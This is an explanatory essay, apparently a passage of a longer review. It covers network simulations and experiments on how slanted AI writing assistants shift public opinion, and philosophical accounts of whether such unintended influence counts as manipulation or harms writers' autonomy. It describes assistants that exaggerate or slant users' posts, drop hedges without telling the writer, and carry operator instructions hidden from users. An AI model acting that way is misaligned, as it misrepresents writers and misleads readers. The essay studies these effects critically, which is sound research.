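For a more realistic test, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the simulation on a map of part of Twitter, with about 81,000 accounts and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to the edits that Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, had made to real posts. They gave each account an invented starting opinion near 0.25 or 0.75 and a stubbornness close to a chosen average, then picked some accounts at random to use the assistant, which edited every post from those accounts.

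In the main example, 40% of accounts leaned in favour of abortion and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without the assistant, average opinion stayed against abortion for all 100 rounds. The more accounts used the assistant, the more favourable the final average was, in line with the bias of Gemma's edits. Simulations with Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then fixed adoption at 60% and varied the average stubbornness and the share of accounts that leaned in favour. The final shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people weren't stubborn, the two camps were nearly equal, and the assistant favoured the smaller one.

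The figure of 8.9 is the largest ratio across many settings, and even at that ratio a one-off bias of 0.01 would move opinion by less than 0.09. In the straight-line version, the factor is always below (1 − s)/s, where s is stubbornness, so a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. People that pliable give about nine-tenths or more of the weight to what others post. The fitted curves don't have to obey this limit, but the comparison gives an idea of how easily swayed a population would have to be to produce such a factor.

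When only some people use the assistant, the lasting shift in opinion shrinks less than proportionally, because people who never use it still read posts by people who do. In the worked example, if 60% of people used the assistant and were spread evenly through the network, the lasting shift would be about 0.044, more than two-thirds of the shift if everyone used it.

In one variation of the model, Tsirtsis and colleagues let users drop the assistant as their opinions became stronger, and let stubbornness weaken as neighbours disagreed more. They report that average opinion moved further towards the assistant's side when opinionated users dropped it faster, and when stubbornness weakened less. Both results are the opposite of what the basic model suggests, and the paper doesn't explain them. Perhaps the edits also toned down strong supporters of the assistant's side, who had more influence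 once they wrote for themselves. Either way, the size of the effect depends on details of behaviour that the researchers had to guess.

### How easily people move

The model's results depend most on the assumption that people shift towards whatever they read. Someone at 0.2 with a stubbornness of 0.3, whose neighbours average 0.8, jumps to 0.62 and changes sides in a single round. No one knows how long a round lasts in real life. *Towards Consensus* (2022) says of the Friedkin-Johnsen model in general that contact with a very different opinion may in reality have no effect, or even strengthen the original view.

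In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss contested political topics in small online groups over four three-minute rounds. Some participants had message suggestions from GPT-4o. The assistants weren't slanted towards either side of a topic, but unlike ordinary assistants, one version had instructions to reinforce each participant's own stance and the other had instructions to look for common ground.

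Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, which suggests that a stubbornness of 0.3 is far too low for a single conversation. If that value is right at all, it would have to describe what happens over months or years. Participants spent only twelve minutes with strangers and updating was optional, so the result doesn't show that people never change their minds.

People also did things that the simulations leave out. About a third left their group after each round. With the assistant that sought common ground, the groups became more mixed in opinion than without AI, although hardly anyone had changed their mind. An assistant can therefore alter who talks to whom, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues keep the network fixed. Use of the assistant was also uneven. Over 70% of participants took fewer than half of their messages from it, but the heaviest users sent the most messages.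 That would give an assistant more influence than its number of users suggests.

### Taking edited posts at face value

Readers in the model take the position in the edited post to be the writer's own. This is plausible, since readers in Röttger and colleagues' trials, who didn't know that AI might be involved, judged writers by the assisted text. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, people sent 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted without changing a word, so writers don't seem to correct much before posting.

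Readers who know the writer, or who have noticed that everyone's posts now sound enthusiastic, might discount what they read. If they discounted half of the assistant's change, m would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and the lasting shift in the worked example would fall by about 40%, from 0.064 to 0.038. The reduction is less than half because the network amplifies gentler edits slightly more.

The model may also understate the influence, because it leaves out any effect of the text writers publish on their own opinions. Researchers found such an effect in the belief experiments, at least when they had slanted the assistant.

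The simulations treat a classifier's score as the strength of a person's opinion and average it with other people's. But the score is the classifier's confidence that a text is in favour, and a calm supporter who writes clearly can score 0.95. If a score rises only because the edit removed some sarcasm, readers who would have understood the original have no reason to move any further. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates conversations in words because numerical models generally leave out the content and framing of messages. The direction of the shift in the simulations is therefore more believable than its size.

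A real assistant's bias also doesn't stay constant for 100 rounds. Developers replace language models, and an operator can change the effect with a line of text. Grok's lopsided explanations of abortion posts came from a guideline to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026). Deleting that guideline would change what every user of the feature reads from then on.

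### Rival assistants and exaggeration

If people use different assistants, the biases might cancel out. Suppose half the people in the worked example used an assistant with a neutral point of 0.7 and the other half used one with a neutral point of 0.3. The average opinion wouldn't move, though both assistants would pull strong opinions towards the middle. With a 70/30 split, the average would shift by about 0.025 instead of 0.064.

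Real assistants may not differ enough for their leanings to cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers mostly leaned the same way, so competition between them would offset little of the effect. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found more variety when language models played the people in simulated discussions. GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, Llama shifted all of them downwards, and Claude mainly amplified the negative ones. One-sided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus when the simulated people had no stubbornness, and had little effect when they did. Cancellation also requires the assistants to be evenly mixed among users. If supporters of a policy choose the assistant that leans their way and opponents choose the other, the assistants could push the two groups further apart.

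Exaggeration doesn't fit the straight-line formula. Because m is below 1, every edit moves a post towards v, so a strong supporter's post goes from 0.9 to 0.86. But Röttger and colleagues found that ordinary assistants made writers seem more extreme.

Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, cover that case with two groups whose opinions run from −1 to 1. If everyone reads the same mixture of posts, an assistant that rewrites them can't split the groups, however much it exaggerates, because both groups receive the same input. It can only push them in the same direction. Splitting them requires that people mostly read their own side. Let g be the factor by which the assistant multiplies small opinions and η the share of the difference between the groups that survives mixing. If people respond one-for-one to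 what they read, their equations imply that groups near neutral start to separate when

g × η > 1

An assistant that makes mild opinions 1.5 times as strong (g = 1.5) would separate the groups if 80% of the difference survived (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) but not if 50% did (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), because the product must exceed 1. Without exaggeration, g is 1, so the product can never exceed 1. Even if the groups separate, they may not stay apart, since in some conditions a slight imbalance moves both to the same side. Nobody has estimated g for a real assistant, so the model shows only that exaggeration and like-minded company could together polarise people.

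### Models trained on assisted text

In all of these models, the assistant never learns. But developers train new AI systems partly on what people publish, much of which is now written with AI help. A new assistant could learn the same slant from a slanted post and then pass it on to more writers.

The loop is real, but it makes a slant keep growing only if something adds to the slant in every cycle. If the developer in the worked example retrains the assistant so that its neutral point matches the average published post, the neutral point drops from 0.7 to 0.59. Each further retraining removes more than half of the remaining slant, because people's starting opinions keep pulling the text back. If a new generation instead started with the opinions the last one ended with, the shift would become permanent, but it would stop at about 0.07.

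Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people may mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them by a language model, for independent evidence. In their mathematical version, users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes noisy observations, tells the model what they believe, and receives a summary of everyone's beliefs. They don't realise that the summary already includes their own view, so they count it twice and become more confident. The model learns from that added confidence and passes it on.

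Let a be the weight the model gives each user's belief, b the weight each user gives the model's, and N − 1 the number of users. Each pass through the loop between users and model multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)ab. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence dies away and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence can accumulate, and the group settles on a false answer with certainty. With 100 users, the product is 1 if both weights are 0.1 and 4 if both are 0.2. Qiu and colleagues add that large groups don't automatically pass the threshold, since people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows.

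Here an early chance error gets locked in, and it need not match any initial slant in the model. The theorem also concerns questions with a true answer, and "Is AI good for schools?" may not have one.

Their evidence is mixed. They first had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority. The same model played the authority, which had read everyone's opinions. Opinions on all four topics clustered near one extreme. But the software specified how much the agents should trust the authority, and copies of one small model may agree with each other more readily than people do.

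Qiu and colleagues then analysed a year of real conversations between about 167,000 users and ordinary versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages should narrow faster after each switch to a newer version. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. A new version may also attract different requests. They call the evidence early-stage and write that they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

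Other work suggests that such loops make opinion more uniform without pushing it towards one side. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model with a platform that predicts each person's opinion, influences them with the prediction, and retrains on what they express next. The more strongly people respond to the platform, the smaller their remaining differences, and in the limit everyone agrees, even if they resist one another's influence. This happens even when the predictions are accurate and have no slant. The platform is closer to a recommender than to a writing assistant, and *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) describes the effect of using several competing platforms as an open question.

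*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) provides the closest test of feedback through text. It describes a series of small models trained on political tweets that earlier models had generated. The tweets remained about politics, but a growing share were politically neutral. If posts written with AI assistance affect future assistants in the same way, political writing would become blander rather than increasingly slanted. However, the experiment included no human writers and no raters to reward livelier posts.

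## Whether influence without intent can be manipulation

In the network models, a biased edit has the same effect whether or not anyone intended the bias, but philosophers disagree about whether the edit counts as manipulation. Some define manipulation by the influencer's aims, others by how the influence works or the state it leaves the person in.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each illuminates some problems and leaves others in the dark. A developer who thinks manipulation must be hidden will look for undisclosed influence, while one who thinks of it as social pressure will look for nagging and guilt trips, so they will probably build different products.

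The schools post is a useful test case because the ordinary assistant and the teaching-software seller's slanted one could both suggest "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The edit can influence the writer, who accepts it and may come to believe it, and the post's readers.

### Accounts that require intent

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily detect it if they tried. Rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option, are different because people usually notice them. Susser and colleagues consider nutrition labels harmless, but think that putting healthy food at eye level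 in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative because it exploits a bias people aren't aware of.

On this definition, the ordinary assistant doesn't manipulate anyone, even if few people notice its influence, because nobody intends to change their views on AI in schools. The operator of the slanted assistant does intend to change people's views, and hides the instruction. It is less clear that the operator exploits a weakness, but a good candidate is people's tendency to accept a fluent sentence when they are in a hurry.

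The main objection is that people can manipulate each other openly. In an example by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". He knows this will make her feel guilty, and her guilt leads her to cancel. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* adds the case of a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Janice's father doesn't seem to be hiding anything.

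Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on how alert the target is. If a writer guessed why the button favours AI in schools, the operator's conduct would no longer be manipulation, even though the operator hadn't done anything differently. Susser and colleagues partially answer this by treating the attempt to hide the influence as central and tying the target's unawareness only to whether the manipulation *succeeds*. On their account, the operator would still have attempted manipulation, which is probably enough to justify blame.

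According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only that you aim to get another person to do what you want and are reckless about how you achieve it, even if you aren't aware of the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

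An operator that learns its button's edits favour AI in schools, and leaves the button as it is, may well be reckless. Baron's conditions aren't met, however, unless the operator also wants, consciously or not, people to think better of AI in schools. But the operator does want people to post more. If it doesn't care whether the edits misrepresent writers, it may be manipulating them into posting, with any change in opinion as a side effect.

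Baron's earlier work describes manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in how much, and by what means, one tries to influence others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this covers too much. Someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who has asked them to stop is overdoing it, but isn't manipulating. The recklessness requirement may solve this, because a person who sticks to good arguments is at least careful about the method.

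In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle asks what very different cases of manipulation have in common. In one case, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle argues that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is on something that matters less to the decision.

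The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Noggle among those who judge these faults by the influencer's own standards. On this view, an operator who spreads enthusiasm about AI in schools is manipulating people if they privately doubt that AI will transform schools, but not if they sincerely believe it will. With an ordinary assistant, nobody is trying to mislead anyone about AI in schools.

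Noggle's account has trouble explaining manipulative pressure, because a parent who buys a phone to end a teenager's nagging may see the situation clearly. Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader account, in which manipulators induce mistakes of any kind, including giving in against your better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works that way. The dispute matters little for writing assistants, because a rewrite that the user can discard exerts hardly any pressure.

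### Accounts that look at the influence itself

Barnhill's definition is close to Noggle's but doesn't mention an attempt. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the relevant ideals, in ways that typically or probably aren't in the person's interest. You can apply this definition without knowing what anyone wanted. Suppose the post makes parents more hopeful about AI in schools than the evidence justifies, and they choose a worse school because of its software. That could be manipulation under her definition, whichever assistant produced the text.

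According to Susser and colleagues, Allen Wood understands manipulation as influence that circumvents people's capacity to deliberate rationally. Wood also allows for manipulation without a manipulator, so his view could cover cases in which no developer, operator or model intends the influence. The sentence "Let's embrace the potential of AI" gives no reason to embrace it, so any influence it has probably comes from its tone.

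If manipulation does not require intent, however, far too many things could count as manipulators. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and two colleagues make this objection in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Their example is a streak of mud that frightens a superstitious walker. The mud affects the walker's emotions without giving them a good reason to be afraid, but it would be absurd to accuse it of manipulation.

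Their shorter article, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), makes the same point with a person instead of the mud. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship centered on drinking. At dinner he sees someone who looks like his former partner and suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

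Requiring intent again would exclude the mud and the stranger, but also algorithms that seem manipulative. Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and adverts that interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing American users of all political views propaganda for an insurrection, along with adverts for guns, because even those who are repelled by the videos keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this.

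Their solution is to ask why the behaviour exists. It counts as manipulation if:

- it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
- this tendency partly explains why the behaviour is there.

The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda gets people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. By contrast, the mud's effect of frightening people doesn't explain why it is on the path, and the stranger's looks have nothing to do with Daniel. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and that companies have a duty to take precautions before releasing it.

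In the same volume, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt also try to explain manipulation without a guilty individual. According to Jongepier and Klenk, the three see manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than something traceable to one person's intentions.

The explanatory condition works well for the mud, the stranger and the algorithm. The weak point is the word "bypass", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as a problem for a whole family of definitions. Taken literally, it excludes most ordinary manipulation, including Janice's case, since she thinks about her parents' fear before she decides. A looser reading includes harmless influences such as dressing up for a job interview, because one smart outfit is little evidence of what a person is like from day to day. The explanatory condition doesn't exclude the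 outfit either, since people wear smart clothes to interviews because such clothes make a good impression.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk defines manipulation by why the influencer chose a method, rather than by whether the influence bypasses reason. According to *(Online) Manipulation*, someone manipulates if they use a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. A manipulator may still happen to give excellent reasons. Klenk's later article, *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Klenk would call this manipulative, because she cares only about whether the arguments work.

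The earlier version requires the influencer to have an aim, though perhaps not a conscious one. The later version requires only that the influence have a function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, even if no individual designer intended this. Klenk also now calls manipulators "indifferent" rather than "careless", since many of them plan with great care.

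The ordinary assistant's rewrite presumably has the function of giving writers something they will accept and post. If revealing reasons played no part in why the system favoured "Let's embrace the potential of AI", the assistant may be manipulating writers into posting. That doesn't mean it manipulates anyone's opinion of AI in schools, because changing that opinion isn't its function. The slanted assistant does have that function, so it manipulates opinion unless the operator chose its method to show people real reasons for using AI in schools.

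One objection to Klenk's account is that it makes manipulation extremely common. Klenk accepts that very many economic transactions would count, because sellers don't choose their methods to reveal buyers' reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents, for instance, often have to influence small children in ways that don't appeal to reasons. This is consistent, but people who ask whether an assistant manipulates them usually want to know whether something is wrong, and on Klenk's account a "yes" doesn't tell them. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI as manipulative "remains a key challenge".

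### Where the influence leaves people

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, ignores both the influencer's state of mind and the method, and looks at where people end up. The standard is what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". You are in semi-ideal conditions for a question or a choice if:

- you have received all the relevant information available to the public, and
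- you have had enough time to think, given how difficult the matter is.

Tarsney's conditions don't require people to know any secrets, reason well or reach the right conclusion. Tarsney keeps them modest so that researchers could put people in similar conditions and see what they think.

A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices. If the schools post changes only what readers believe, it may be deceptive but not manipulative. If it also leads them to vote for a school budget they would reject on informed reflection, it is manipulative too.

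Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50% chance that AI tutors would improve results at the local school, and under semi-ideal conditions would endorse 60%. A post that moves the parent to 65% isn't deceptive, because the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. A post that moves them to 80% is deceptive, because the gap grows to 20 points, even though the post pushed them in the right direction. (One parent is only an illustration, since the definition concerns what a statement tends to do.)

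Tarsney doesn't require intent for manipulation, because people disagree about whether AI systems have mental states and because a persuasive system can be dangerous whether or not it has them. Tarsney doesn't require covertness either, since an advert can manipulate people who know it is an advert. The standard is each person's own informed view, to keep developers and regulators from deciding what everyone ought to believe.

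This standard, though, can permit dishonest methods if they produce the right belief. If the post cited an invented study and moved the parent from 50% to exactly 60%, it wouldn't be deceptive about AI tutors. Tarsney could reply that it is still deceptive about the study. But if the post got the same result by flattering the parent, it might not create any false belief. Tarsney would probably accept this, having argued that outcomes matter more than whether an influence bypasses deliberation.

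The definition also makes honest mistakes deceptive, which would be unfair to a sincere person. But Tarsney proposes a stricter rule for AI-generated text, not a description of how people ordinarily use the word. AI systems can produce misleading text in large quantities and tailor it to individuals, so mild forms of deception that we tolerate from each other could do more harm when they come from AI.

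### Verdicts on the schools post

The table applies each account to the edited post. Unless otherwise noted, the verdicts concern influence on people's views or choices about AI in schools.

| Account | Ordinary assistant | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes, if the operator hides the influence and exploits a weakness |
| Baron | No, though the operator may be manipulating writers into posting | Yes, if the operator is reckless about how the edit works |
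| Noggle (1996) | No | Only if the operator thinks the enthusiasm is unjustified |
| Barnhill | Yes, if it gives people unjustified hopes that are bad for them | Same as for the ordinary assistant |
| Wood | Yes, if it circumvents people's deliberation | Same as for the ordinary assistant |
| Pepp and colleagues | Only if it bypasses reasoning and the wording is there partly for that reason | Yes, if it bypasses reasoning, since the operator chose the slant for its influence |
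| Klenk | No, though the assistant may be manipulating writers into posting | Yes, unless the operator chose the method to reveal reasons |
| Tarsney | Yes, if it moves choices away from those people would endorse on informed reflection | Same as for the ordinary assistant |

The slanted assistant can count as manipulative on every account, but only if certain conditions are met. The ordinary assistant is clearly not manipulative on the accounts that require intent, while on most of the others the answer depends on facts that nobody has established. For example, Röttger and colleagues found that AI paragraphs could persuade readers, but did not establish whether confident wording or better-explained reasons persuaded them.

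Whether influence without intent can be manipulation may not have a yes-or-no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book in which Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. In Cohen's view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of the typical features of manipulation it has and how strongly it has them. These features include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

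The ordinary assistant has some of the features on Cohen's list. A writer who clicks "improve" doesn't expect the text to take a new position, and most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study objected to seeming more extreme. But the assistant lacks another feature on the list, the intention to operate people like a mechanism. It is therefore at most a weak case of manipulation, weaker than the slanted assistant.

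In later work, Barnhill also argued that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge and asking whether it is a problem. This seems the better approach for ordinary assistants. A writer and an operator could agree that an assistant shouldn't delete "might" without telling the writer, even if they never agreed on whether the deletion was manipulation.

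### When raters reward confidence

Preference training is a hard case for Pepp and colleagues because it shapes an assistant's behaviour according to how that behaviour affects people. If the assistant writes confidently because raters preferred confident edits, its effect on raters explains the confidence. But raters can like a text without changing their minds because of it, and they are neither the writer of the post nor its intended readers.

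A café may keep selling a coffee because customers like the taste. The coffee also keeps them awake at night, but that isn't why the café sells it. If customers keep coming back because they depend on the caffeine, then its effect does explain why the coffee is still on the menu, even if the owner has never thought about caffeine. For preference training, the question is which effect of confident prose led people to rate it highly.

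Raters are readers too, and some may choose a confident edit because it convinces them that AI belongs in schools. If its tone convinces them rather than its reasons, then confident prose persists partly because it persuades people in a way that bypasses their reasoning. It would then meet both of Pepp and colleagues' conditions, even though no developer wanted to persuade anyone.

But a rater who already supports AI in schools may reward a text because they agree with it. The assistant then picks up the rater's opinion without having changed anyone's mind. Preference training would still have caused the slant, but not because the slant was persuasive.

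The effect on *writers* is a more natural explanation. A rater who compares two edits decides whether a new version is good enough to use, which is roughly what the writer will do later. Confident prose would then persist because people in the writer's position tend to accept it. This resembles the Instagram algorithm if they accept it against their better judgement. But the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study kept choosing the AI paragraph after a disclaimer about the distortion, so some may have knowingly accepted the distortion in return for clearer prose, which isn't obviously a failure of reason.

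Perhaps neither effect explains the confidence. Raters may reward clarity, and confident wording may accompany it, much as extremity did in Röttger and colleagues' trials. The confident tone would then be like the sleepless nights in the café, a real effect that doesn't explain why anyone kept the product. Or the tone might come from pre-training, in which case the ratings would have at most preserved it.

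These explanations may all be partly true, and experiments that vary what raters see could help separate them. For now, the assistant's confidence seems more likely to come from its effect on people in the writer's position, or to be a by-product of clarity, than to come from persuasion, because developers usually ask raters which answer is better, not whether it changed their minds. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the ordinary assistant's confidence therefore probably isn't manipulation of readers' opinions, although it might be manipulation of writers into accepting the text. That conclusion would change if an operator trained the assistant on how many readers a post won over, because the assistant would then keep whatever wording persuades people, whether or not it gives them reasons.

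On Klenk's account, whether a writing assistant manipulates people depends partly on what raters reward during training. If they prefer edits that explain a point better, the training isn't indifferent to reasons. But deleting "might" reveals no reason and hides how sure the writer was. Tarsney's verdict depends only on the finished text's effect on people, not on the training history.

A developer may also discover that raters reward unjustified confidence and keep using their ratings unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that an algorithm could count as manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. On this view, the developer could be held responsible without having meant to mislead anyone. The view still requires an account of which ways are manipulative, but it bases fault on what the developer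 knew and failed to fix rather than on what it wanted.

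## What unintended influence does to a writer's autonomy

A writer can lose something even when nobody tried to change what they think and there may be no one to blame. Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides autonomy, or self-rule, into independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to govern yourself. An ordinary assistant that turns "AI might be a useful tool" into "Let's embrace the potential of AI" probably leaves the writer's independence from manipulation intact. Whether it damages their capacity to govern themselves depends on what makes a sentence, or the opinion behind it, the writer's own.

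### What makes an attitude your own

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When the addict gives in, he is moved by "a force other than his own", as course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt. A "wanton", by contrast, has conflicting desires but no preference about which one he acts on.

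A writer who reads the new sentence and is glad to be someone who writes that way passes Frankfurt's test, wherever the sentence came from. A writer who wants to sound measured, but keeps accepting the livelier version because it's there and they are tired, is a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Many hurried users probably don't care either way, which makes them what Frankfurt calls wantons with respect to that sentence.

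Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also requires people to identify with the influences that motivate them, but adds constraints on how they come to do so. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes the main one: nothing may influence the process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, this rules out psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and "unacceptable social conditioning". An ordinary assistant doesn't coerce writers or, on definitions that require intent, manipulate them. So an edit the writer endorses fails Dworkin's test only if the assistant's influence resembles unacceptable conditioning, and the word "unacceptable" is not specific enough to settle whether it does.

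Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looks instead at how an attitude developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions in full. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention
2. their lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection
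3. their reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose the writer of the schools post becomes more enthusiastic about AI after publishing the edited version, then learns why. The assistant had learned to delete "might" because raters liked confident prose, and the writer's view had shifted to match the post. The new enthusiasm is the writer's own only if they would have let this happen had they known the cause, even if they were happy with it until then. Because the first condition is partly hypothetical, an influence can go unnoticed without reducing autonomy.

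The participant in *Reactive Writers* who didn't mind having drifted from a neutral position came close to taking this test. But accepting the drift isn't quite the same as accepting its cause, an assistant that researchers had slanted.

Christman's account is about desires, and the 1991 paper leaves open whether it also applies to beliefs. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes Christman's approach as covering how people acquire both. Beliefs raise an extra problem, since a writer might not mind that their beliefs have shifted and still want to know whether the evidence supports the new ones.

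Christman also accepts that people can autonomously want others to shape their choices in strange ways. On this view, a busy person who knows how an assistant tends to change text but still leaves the wording to it is exercising autonomy.

Other philosophers think autonomy depends on a person's social situation as well as their attitudes. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two versions of this view. In one, relationships and surroundings help people develop and exercise autonomy. In the other, a person's social standing is part of what autonomy is.

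An Indian writer whose assistant keeps offering stock phrases in place of the details of Diwali may come to trust their own way of writing less, and some philosophers consider self-trust essential to autonomy. Or the writer may gladly accept the phrases because colleagues take American-sounding English more seriously. Frankfurt would see no threat to autonomy in that, but someone who thinks autonomy requires freedom from such pressure would. The usual objection to this stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that if choices made under social constraint never count as autonomous, the word applies only to lives that the theorist approves of.

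Social accounts of autonomy can also count in favor of assistants. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, draw on the idea that autonomous decisions always depend on social supports and other people's knowledge, and suggest that language models could provide some of that support when patients consent to treatment. Someone who gets a fair hearing for the first time because an assistant fixed their English has arguably gained autonomy.

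### The case that little is wrong

Nobody writes without influence, so an assistant's influence can't be wrong merely because it comes from outside. Teachers train people to open with a thesis, dictionaries settle what words mean, newspaper editors cut hedges, and even private reflection uses a language that other people made. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that the solitary author was always a myth that hides how much creativity depends on archives and other people's labour.

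The "Improve my post" button also can't avoid having some default. If it keeps every "might", people who hedge out of habit will still sound less sure than they are, and if it deletes them, people with real doubts will sound too sure. The button could avoid affecting how anyone comes across only by leaving the text unchanged.

The writer also approves the result. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that accountability for a paper's content comes from submitting it, not from composing it. Senior scientists already vouch for papers they may not have written a word of. By the same reasoning, whoever publishes the enthusiastic post makes it their own. Mollema, in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, discusses a similar proposal by Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues that the author of AI-assisted work is a skilled curator of texts.

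Delegating some of the work may even improve a person's thinking. In *AI and Individuality*, Hedoin quotes the philosopher Carlo Cordasco, who can now sketch an argument and test the main objections in an afternoon instead of a fortnight. Cordasco finds it easier to abandon a bad idea after an afternoon's work than after weeks.

### Whether acceptance amounts to consent

These arguments refute the claim that any outside influence destroys autonomy, but they don't show that every influence is acceptable. An assistant must have some default, but that default doesn't have to turn mild opinions into strong ones. Will Kymlicka's reply to a similar challenge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that autonomous people need to be able to question any particular attachment, but don't need to step back from all of them at once.

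Schuklenk's argument is about who is accountable for a text, which is separate from whether the text says what that person thinks. A press officer, for example, is accountable for a statement even if she privately disagrees with it. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* makes a related reply to the comparison with editors and research assistants. Their help is normal in academic writing, but the text is still presumed to express what its author meant.

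Accepting a suggested sentence is a form of consent, but only to what the writer has seen. Someone who reads "Let's embrace the potential of AI" and clicks "post" has agreed to publish those words, but not to any later change in their own opinion.

A writer's agreement to suggested words is weaker evidence of autonomy if the suggestion influenced the standard they judged it by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general problem for accounts of autonomy based on endorsement, which is that whatever distorted a person's desires may also have distorted their judgement of those desires. Checking that judgement would require another judgement, which would itself need checking, and so on.

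In *Writing is thinking*, O'Sullivan argues that an idea is much vaguer before it is written down than it seems afterwards, and so rejects the common defence that "the idea was mine" and the machine only expressed it. If O'Sullivan is right, a writer who sees the assistant's version before writing their own may have no settled view to judge it by.

Taken alone, the worry about distorted standards would also count against good teachers, who shape the standards by which their pupils later judge them. The worry is stronger when writers, unlike those in Röttger and colleagues' main study, have no earlier version to compare with the suggestion.

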